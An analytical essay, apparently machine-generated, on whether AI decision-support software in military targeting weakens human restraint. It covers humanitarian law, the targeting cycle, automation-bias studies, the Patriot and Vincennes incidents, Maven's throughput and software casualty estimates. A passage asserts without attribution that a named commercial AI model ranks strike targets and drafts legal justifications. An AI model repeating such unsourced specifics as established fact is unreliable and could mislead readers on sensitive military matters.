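# Human and machine authority over military force: does shared decision-making weaken restraint?

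## What restrains military force, and where do algorithms enter the decision?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. Commanders, intelligence analysts and lawyers divide the work, and computers have helped with the calculations for decades. In the past ten years, some armed forces have added software that learns from data and finds or ranks possible targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military uses one such system, Maven, in every regional command. Israel has reportedly used two others, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Under this arrangement, called shared authority, software shapes a decision that a person formally makes or can stop. The dispute is over whether shared authority weakens restraint, meaning anything that leads a decision-maker to delay, limit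 or forgo force.

### The restraints

International humanitarian law, which the US military calls the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. The main treaty text on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977). The legal scholar Queguiner explains that its basic rule is distinction, which requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

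Whether an object is a military objective can change over time. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US targeting manual, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school qualifies while enemy troops hold positions inside it but may stop qualifying when they leave, so a judgement that was correct when made can be wrong by the time of an attack.

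The duty to take precautions obliges planners to do what is feasible to verify a target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This rule allows attacks that planners know will kill civilians, and planners must weigh lives against military advantage with no common unit for comparing them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that all these rules apply to attacks planned with AI, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject adds that humans remain legally responsible.

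Law is one of several restraints on military force. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and within what limits troops may fight, and a government can make them stricter than the law for political reasons. Military lawyers advise at every level of command, though the commander makes the decision. Risk to one's own side is another restraint, and planners estimate the chance that an aircraft will reach its target given enemy defences, weather and mechanical failure. Political consequences matter too. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) made public a Pentagon manual, which warns that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

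Hesitation to kill is harder to locate in the targeting process. A person who has to order or cause a death may balk or ask for another look, but no phase of the process exists to produce that reaction. If hesitation restrains force at all, it does so through the people who carry out the other steps. A change in how they work could therefore remove it without any change to the written procedure.

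### One planned strike

US doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets known in advance, from dynamic targeting, for those found during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Deliberate targeting leaves the most room for review. The 2018 manual describes it in detail, but some of those details may have changed. Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, based on documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets.

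The process starts with a commander's objectives. Analysts study the enemy as a set of systems (air defence, fuel supply, command) and nominate a building, unit or person whose loss would serve those objectives. They open an electronic folder on it, and others add images, intelligence and legal notes. Software now plays a large part in this step. It can sift drone video and intercepted communications and generate names. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes lists built from correlations, in which a person becomes a potential target because their daily habits resemble those of other suspects. An early example was Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly scored mobile phone users in Pakistan on how closely their calls and travel matched those of terrorist couriers.

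The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the target is what the folder describes. US doctrine makes this step optional and reserves it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. If the agencies express doubt, their answer does not bind the commander. In the validation step that follows, a board or similar body tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Planners also consult the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software supplies facts at this stage, since the target lists and the no-strike list are in the same national database, and a wrong entry there can mislead everyone who later consults it.

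Planners then match a weapon to the target and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to civilians and civilian objects. Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2018) give an example of what a decision-maker may see. The target is a headquarters, the weapon is a Mk-82 bomb, and the purpose is to weaken a force's ability to attack civilians in Tripoli. The estimate is written as "D:250, N:12", apparently meaning 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the sheet ends with an instruction to attack only at night. That restriction depends entirely on the two casualty figures. Programs already calculate weapon effects, and some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. Under US doctrine, the decision to strike must not rest on casualty figures alone, and the most sensitive cases go to the defense secretary or the president.

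Legal review spans several stages of targeting. Lawyers should take part from early on, advise on target validation and help the commander apply proportionality to the collateral damage estimate. Software has begun to appear in this work too. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US company that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose a munition.

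Staff present a draft list of targets, ranked by priority, to the commander, who can approve, reject or change it. The list may hold more targets than the available weapons and aircraft can strike, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. A program that ranks targets can therefore influence which ones fall above the line, and so which people are likely to come under attack that day.

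Crews and controllers must still confirm the target's identity before they fire, and software can help by tracking a phone or a vehicle. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and whether to strike again. Their reports can automatically update the databases used for the next round of folders.

### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and produces assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort such systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and one product may do all three. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons.

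According to Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something intervenes. The same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it, so the main safeguard is that person's ability to challenge the output. However, some machines can operate either way. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator launches the missile, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

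"In the loop" means that a person must approve each action before it happens. "On the loop" means that a person supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The labels describe a person's place in the sequence, but not what that person knows, how long they have to decide or whether their refusal would take effect. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise find that having a human in or on the loop guarantees no particular quality of involvement.

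US policy on autonomy focuses on weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out a program that only recommends targets. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed an update of the procedures under this directive, according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026) to the defense secretary.

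### How advice shapes a decision

An adviser without a vote can still determine the outcome, and software does so in several ways. One is by selecting what a commander sees. The commander can reject any target on a list but cannot easily consider targets or doubts that were left off it.

Algorithms can also compress several decisions into one. A descriptive program might report that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle and leave the rest to the staff. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contrasts this with a prescriptive output that gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. That output combines identification, threat assessment and choice of weapon, each of which once involved people who could object. The user decides only whether to trust the system, which is harder to judge when the system combines more steps.

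Speed makes this worse. The ICRC cites estimates that analysis could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. Some of the time saved was presumably idle, but in some of it people had second thoughts. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, adds to the problem. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of a mild version, in which automatic weather feeds could lead staff to make risky targeting decisions on expired data without knowing whether a forecaster had looked at it.

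Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Whether they do so in a given headquarters is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing what to count.

### What dilution means

Dilution occurs when a human check formally remains in place but becomes less likely to stop a wrongful or reckless use of force. The simplest measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that human review stops. If a person still signs off on every strike but the catch rate falls from one half to one fifth, the check has been diluted.

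This differs from the error rate per strike, and both differ from the total harm done. Suppose staff receive *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and review catches a share *c* of the wrong ones while passing every sound one. Then the number of wrongful strikes is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), and their share of all strikes is *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*). Some invented figures illustrate the difference.

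| | Recommendations | Wrong | Stopped | Catch rate | Wrongful strikes | Share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 11% |
| With software, same volume | 100 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 | 4% |
| With software, ten times the volume | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 4% |

Review is weakened equally in both software cases, but wrongful strikes fall by more than half in one and quadruple in the other, even though each strike in the second case is more likely to be right than before. In that case, an army could advertise its better accuracy while its critics pointed to the dead, and both would be telling the truth. Total harm also includes civilians killed in lawful, proportionate attacks, so it can grow with the number of strikes even if none is wrongful.

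A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a fair test must also count the sound recommendations that reviewers block. If software removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and the catch rate will drop even if reviewers are just as careful. The cleanest test gives the same wrong recommendations to comparable reviewers, some using the machine and others working without it. Wars rarely provide such a comparison, and battlefield evidence will mostly consist of strikes and deaths, from which researchers have to infer the effect of review.

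One of three competing hypotheses is that shared authority may weaken restraint because people defer to the machine's output or cannot keep up with it. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared that people could not keep up, as the title of Oliverio's (2026) report indicates: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. On Gaza, Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports that decision-support systems can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances.

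Using AI may also leave restraint unchanged. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends Israeli practice by arguing that AI is confined to early intelligence work and that later stages bring corroboration and review by legal advisers. This argument is sound if the later checks are independent, but a lawyer who reads only a file that the software helped compile has little to check it against.

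Shared decision-making may instead strengthen restraint. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Under the law, commanders are expected to assess information from all available sources, and software that reads what analysts have no time to read could reveal that a family is in the building. But supporters of this view often treat two different benefits as one. Software that makes fewer bad recommendations lowers *e*, which may save many lives while leaving the human check as weak as before, or weaker. Only software that helps people notice and reject bad recommendations raises *c*.

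## Do people catch a machine's mistakes when targets come fast?

Human review of targeting software depends on people noticing when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied that ability since the 1990s, mostly with civilian equipment such as cockpit automation and medical software. There is less military evidence, which includes a recent experiment with officer cadets, a few well-documented accidents and figures on how many targets a headquarters can now process in a day.

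### How automation bias arises

People who work with a reliable machine have little reason to check it. Over time, they check less often or less closely and start to treat its answers as evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe this as cognitive offloading, in which people monitor the system and the task less than the system's accuracy or the task's importance warrants. In severe cases, they follow the machine even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

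The resulting errors take two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not looking for a clinic beside a barracks. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because they leave no bad recommendation to examine.

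Habit is a major reason people miss a machine's mistakes. An opinion article, Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with an obscure error message and a prompt to press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so pressing P was almost always right, and operators did it dozens or hundreds of times a day. They also pressed it when the machine was malfunctioning, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

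Better software can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 nominations a day. If the software is wrong one time in ten, the reviewer sees about two mistakes a day and has a reason to keep looking. If it is wrong one time in 200, the reviewer sees a mistake about every ten days, after nearly 200 checks that found nothing. Kahn and colleagues also note that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures, so the mistakes may look more convincing too.

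Less checking can still lead to fewer wrongful strikes if the system is accurate enough. If nobody reviewed the second system at all, 0.5% of its nominations would lead to wrongful strikes, compared with 5% for the first system with a reviewer who caught half its mistakes. Less checking becomes dangerous when the system's accuracy drops, perhaps because the weather has changed or the enemy has started to use decoys, and the reviewer does not know it and has lost the habit of checking.

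Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's output when following it would have been better. They sometimes do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* treats distrust mainly as waste, because armies pay for systems that soldiers then refuse to use. Whether distrust restrains force depends on what the machine recommends. An officer who dismisses a false claim that a house is a command post shows restraint, but one who dismisses a correct warning that the house is full of civilians may kill them.

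### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a very small course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

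Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then five easier test rounds and five harder ones. Test rounds had a limit of ten or seven seconds, and some features were partly or fully obscured. A careful person could always work out the answer from the picture in the easier rounds, but this was impossible in some of the harder ones because one of the three features was hidden.

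After giving an answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice, saw their first answer again, and could keep or change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still under test. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and they could not change their answer.

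Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, but the paper reports several rates that do not all measure the same thing.

| What the figure counts | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Any change of answer, lower figures in the paper's text (probably easier rounds only) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switching to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with right or wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
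| Switching to the AI's wrong answer, easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Not switching to the AI's right answer, as a share of easier rounds with right or wrong AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows count every change of answer, for better or worse. The lower two seem to cover only the five easier rounds, which would fit the numbers, but the paper does not specify this. If so, the public changed their answers in about a third of the harder rounds and cadets in about a fifth, roughly three times as often as in the easier rounds. People apparently relied on advice most when they could not check it. That may have been sensible in the experiment, but it is a worrying habit in a headquarters, where reviewers can often check a nomination only against the software's own file.

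The paper's headline rates of automation bias, the 9.0% and 3.9% in the third row, understate the problem. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The fourth row excludes those rounds. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed that it was, members of the public switched to its answer nearly one time in five, and cadets about one time in twelve. The estimate for cadets is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) because they made only 20 such errors.

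Cadets must have caught less than the nearly 92% of the machine's mistakes that remains after subtracting the 8.3% switching rate from 100%. Some participants had probably misidentified the aircraft before the AI gave the same wrong answer, so they neither switched nor caught the mistake.

The figures for algorithm aversion are even weaker. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so an aversion rate of 45% across all rounds would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. Their finding that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice is therefore poorly supported. They had predicted less aversion among cadets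 but found no significant difference.

Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). Whether it was described as a human or an AI made almost no difference. The young members of the public hardly responded to either kind of description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets place their trust where testing justifies it. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often. Trust in testing protects an officer only if the tests resemble the battlefield. Air Force Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence rating was 90%.

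### How far the cadet results carry

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, explains the cadets' better performance, though they say they cannot prove it. Greater skill at the task could also explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what random guessing would produce. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of AI. That counts against the skill explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The same analysis also raises doubts about the education explanation, because knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made errors.

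The timing of the surveys adds to the doubt, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But that knowledge might affect whether someone believes an algorithm. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, with men making up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample.

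Targeting staff do a different job from the cadets, who were volunteers with an average age of about 22 and judged ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Experienced officers might be more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are more tired and more used to approving nominations. The order of events probably also made the cadets better at catching mistakes than officers would be. Cadets had to answer before they saw the machine's answer, whereas an officer with a list of nominations starts from the machine's answer and needs a reason to reject it. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

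The larger survey from which the comparison group came suggests that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing nothing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that adults with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. If it holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI.

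According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective system designs lead users to question an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. However, independent verification takes time, and saving time is a main reason for buying the software. Anna Greipl, a researcher on humanitarian law, argues in Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that safeguards such as setting aside time for review are unlikely to suffice, because people tend to miss errors that match their own assumptions. In her example, a system flags a disabled civilian as a threat because of an unusual gait. An officer who holds the same assumption about how harmless people walk will not notice the error.

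### Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

Two sets of accidents with air-defence systems show what happens when people have minutes or less to decide. Both systems predate modern AI, but their crews faced the same problem of whether to believe what a screen showed.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had neglected false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force later concluded that Patriot's operating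 procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

Those crews may have behaved much as the Army had taught them to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the work. This limits what tests of individuals can establish because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, procedures that require too much trust in an algorithm could cause bad outcomes even if no operator were biased.

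The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recorded data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis gave the crew altitudes, speeds and codes, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so they had no such identification to reject. Fogarty's team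 blamed stress and a tendency to fit information to the attack that the crew expected, and also recommended clearer displays of altitude. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

The *Vincennes* therefore shows how unaided judgement can fail under pressure, but it is a poor example of people overruling a machine's advice. A program that flagged the climb and the civilian code might have saved 290 lives, if the crew had believed it. Anyone who argues that shared authority weakens restraint has to compare it with the judgement people actually showed on that ship.

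### Ten times the targets

The number of people killed by mistake depends on the volume of nominations and their error rate as well as the catch rate. A hypothetical headquarters receives 100 nominations, of which 10% are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and pass all the sound ones, so 5 of the 95 strikes, or 5.3%, are wrongful. The headquarters then adopts software that produces 1,000 nominations with a 5% error rate, and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors. Wrongful strikes rise to 40, though their share of all strikes falls to 4.0%.

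Wrongful strikes have risen eightfold, from five to 40, mostly because there are ten times as many targets. The error rate has halved, but reviewers now miss 80% of errors instead of 50%, which multiplies wrongful strikes by 1.6 (10 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 8). If reviewers had still caught half the errors, there would have been 25 wrongful strikes. They would have had to catch 90% to keep the number at five.

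The reviewers would also have had to work much faster. Suppose they have 50 working hours between them. With 100 nominations they can spend half an hour on each, and with 1,000 they have three minutes. The catch rate would fall even if nobody's attitude to machines changed, because they would have less time to open the imagery or telephone the analyst who wrote the original report.

A defender of the software could fairly object that it made ten times as many strikes possible, but this headquarters' commanders decided to carry them out. If they had used the better software to choose 100 targets, as before, even the weaker check would have let through only four wrongful strikes instead of five.

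### What Maven changed

US commanders have used Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. Air Force Times reports that it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranks targets within the system by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven, the same multiple as in the invented headquarters.

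A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a particular target, because planners can prepare folders on fixed sites months ahead and several teams can work at once. But if staff want to recheck old folders before launch, they have to keep up with that rate.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 people. According to the study, as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally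 and worked without a break, each decision would get 72 seconds. Tactical decisions include more than approving strikes, and many may be simple.

Probasco's study also gives the case for the change. It describes the firing process without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission. Many of the 2,000 people presumably copied information from one system to another, and could get a coordinate wrong each time. But some of them could also have noticed that a building did not look like a barracks. The comparison measures how well each group got through its targets but doesn't count the bad targets either group stopped, so it cannot show whether having more people helped catch mistakes.

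The software may also not be more accurate than the people it replaces. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the system that US forces used against Iran, and they cover only the recognition of objects in images, which is one step towards nominating a target. But a force that used Maven to work faster at that level of accuracy would have needed more human checking per target, while Maven's main selling point was that it needed fewer people.

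### The warning to Congress

Critics warned about speed at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to US targeting. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. No witness appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir, whose representatives could have said how long reviewers spend on a target and how often they refuse one.

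Outside the hearing, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) made a similar argument. The campaign group accepts a serious case for military autonomy, including in targeting and decision support, because AI can process information faster than any human team. But it argues that short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The Patriot crew, who had one minute to decide, fits that description. The West Point experiment did not test this claim, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians, not hurried reviewers with unhurried ones.

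## What happens to proportionality when software supplies the estimates?

The West Point cadets were judging whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. Nobody can mark a proportionality decision that way, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Destroying a bridge might delay an enemy column by two days, but officers have no table for converting that delay into a number of civilian lives.

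Some cases are still easy. Killing fifty people to remove one sentry would be excessive on almost any view. But careful officers would disagree about a great many less extreme attacks. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), notes that lawyers still debate how to quantify and compare civilian harm and military advantage, and when the harm becomes excessive.

The law deals with this by judging an attack on what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not on its outcome. If a bomb kills nobody because a family happened to be out, the attack may still have been disproportionate. Diamond and van Benthem (2026), in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, explain that "expected" harm means harm that a reasonable person in the attacker's position would foresee,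 whether or not the actual attacker foresaw it. So a commander cannot avoid the rule by not asking who lives in a building.

A fixed ratio would make the rule much simpler, and the legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed something close to one. On his reading, as Sari describes it, civilian harm counts as incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack expected to hit as many civilians as military targets would then be unlawful without any weighing of harm against military advantage. Sari rejects this as a radical re-reading of the treaty and holds that harm is incidental when it is an undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective, whatever the numbers. The wording supports Sari, because the treaty compares harm with advantage and does not mention the number of targets. But a program could apply only Daniele's test, which it could do by counting.

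### What software can and cannot estimate

Software can help most with questions of fact. It can use phone data, drone video and population data to estimate how many people are in a building. It can also calculate blast effects from the weapon and the structure, and show how both figures change between noon and midnight. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey 2025) lists casualty models, blast-radius calculations and matrices for the risk of civilian harm among the methods already in use. These estimates are predictions, so investigators could in principle compare them with what happened.

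Some of these predictions are better than others. Engineers can test a bomb against a concrete wall, but a count based on phones misses people who have none. Indirect harm is even harder to predict. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, in a paper for Chatham House (2018), gives the example of an attack that damages an electricity system, stopping water purification and causing an outbreak of disease. If that chain of events is foreseeable, the deaths from disease belong in the assessment.

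Even deciding what counts as harm involves legal choices. Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to classify attacks for proportionality. One variant includes psychological harm and the other leaves it out. Diamond and van Benthem report that some lawyers would count psychological conditions only when physical brain trauma causes them, while others would count serious mental harm on its own. Whoever picks the variant takes a side in this dispute, and a commander who sees only the resulting score may not know the dispute exists.

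Military advantage has a factual part too. A model might predict that a bridge will take nine days to repair. The military value of that delay depends on the commander's plan. It may be great if an offensive starts tomorrow, but almost none would remain if headquarters had cancelled the offensive.

Researchers have also tried to compute the last step. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* describes a weighting model that compares incidental harm with the expected advantage. Somebody has to choose the weights or supply the past decisions from which the software derives them. People therefore still make the value judgement, but they make it earlier and without knowledge of the particular attack.

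Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the same institute, concludes that software is unfit to advise on whether an attack is proportionate. The Asser Institute (2023) summarises her reasoning that the assessment is contextual, qualitative and value-laden, whereas these systems work from correlations. A trained model assesses a new attack by its resemblance to earlier cases, and those cases may contain nothing like the fact that matters most. Woodcock also argues that the law requires a certain quality of reasoning as well as a good result, so better results would not fully meet her objection.

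Dorsey's contrast between people and machines is a little too sharp, since commanders also learn from earlier cases and she wants them to train on more of them. Unlike a machine, though, a commander can say which feature of an old case matters in the new one and why, and a lawyer can argue back. That is a good reason for people to keep deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive, but a much weaker reason to refuse a better count of who is in the building.

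### A strike with a mean of four

Suppose software estimates four civilian deaths from a strike on a house used by an enemy commander. The plausible range is 1 to 15, and strikes with an estimate above 5 need approval from a higher headquarters. The uncertainty comes mostly from the basement, where displaced families may be sheltering. These invented figures would produce that estimate.

| Who is in the house | Deaths | Chance | Contribution to the mean |
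|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only, most of them out | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Residents only, most of them at home | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Families in the basement, which partly holds | 11 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Families in the basement, which collapses | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| All cases | | 100% | 4.0 |

Across these cases, the strike kills three people or fewer four times out of five and at least 11 one time in five. The occupied basement accounts for 65% of the expected deaths. A commander who sees only the mean, 4, knows none of this and does not need to refer the strike to the higher headquarters. If the rule compared the cut-off with the top of the range instead of the mean, the commander would have to refer it.

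A commander who sees only the single figure also has no reason to look again. Suppose a drone could watch the entrance for one evening and establish whether families are sheltering in the basement. The estimate would then become 13 if they are and 1.75 if they are not. If the commander struck only when the basement was empty, expected deaths per nomination would fall from 4 to 1.4, and four in five strikes would still go ahead. The duty to take feasible precautions points towards sending the drone, even if a strike with an expected toll of four would have been proportionate.

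A one-in-five chance of at least 11 deaths is plainly foreseeable, so the commander must take it into account. The treaty does not say how to discount harm for its probability. Averaging is one method, but a cautious commander might reasonably give the worst cases more weight than an average does.

### How an estimate could weaken judgement

Dorsey fears that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a calculation, and she develops the argument in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026). Her argument and Woodcock's objections together describe a sequence of four effects, each of which could occur without the others.

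It begins with anchoring, in which the first piece of information has too much influence on later judgement. A commander who has seen the figure 4 may stay close to it even after a new report suggests more people in the house. This is plausible because psychologists have found anchoring in many kinds of numerical judgement, but Dorsey only infers that it applies to commanders. Researchers could test this directly by giving officers the same file with an estimate of either 2 or 8, then showing them all the same new drone report and comparing their decisions. Anchoring does harm when the figure is wrong or out of date and the officer fails to move away from it, but it can also help, since an officer who would have assumed that the house was empty makes a better decision after seeing a 4.

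Uncertainty also disappears from the display. Dorsey argues that an algorithm's output looks more objective and precise than it is. Woodcock adds that commanders may be unable to tell how a learned model reached its figure, and so how much weight to give it. This is partly a matter of design, however, because software can display a range as easily as a mean. The Tripoli teaching slide described earlier gave its casualty figures with no range, and nothing suggests that machine learning produced them. But a better display cannot fix a gap in the data. If nobody has recorded that displaced people are moving into basements, the program will show a range of 1 to 3, and the officer will have more confidence in it than in the wider range of 1 to 15 that reflects the real uncertainty.

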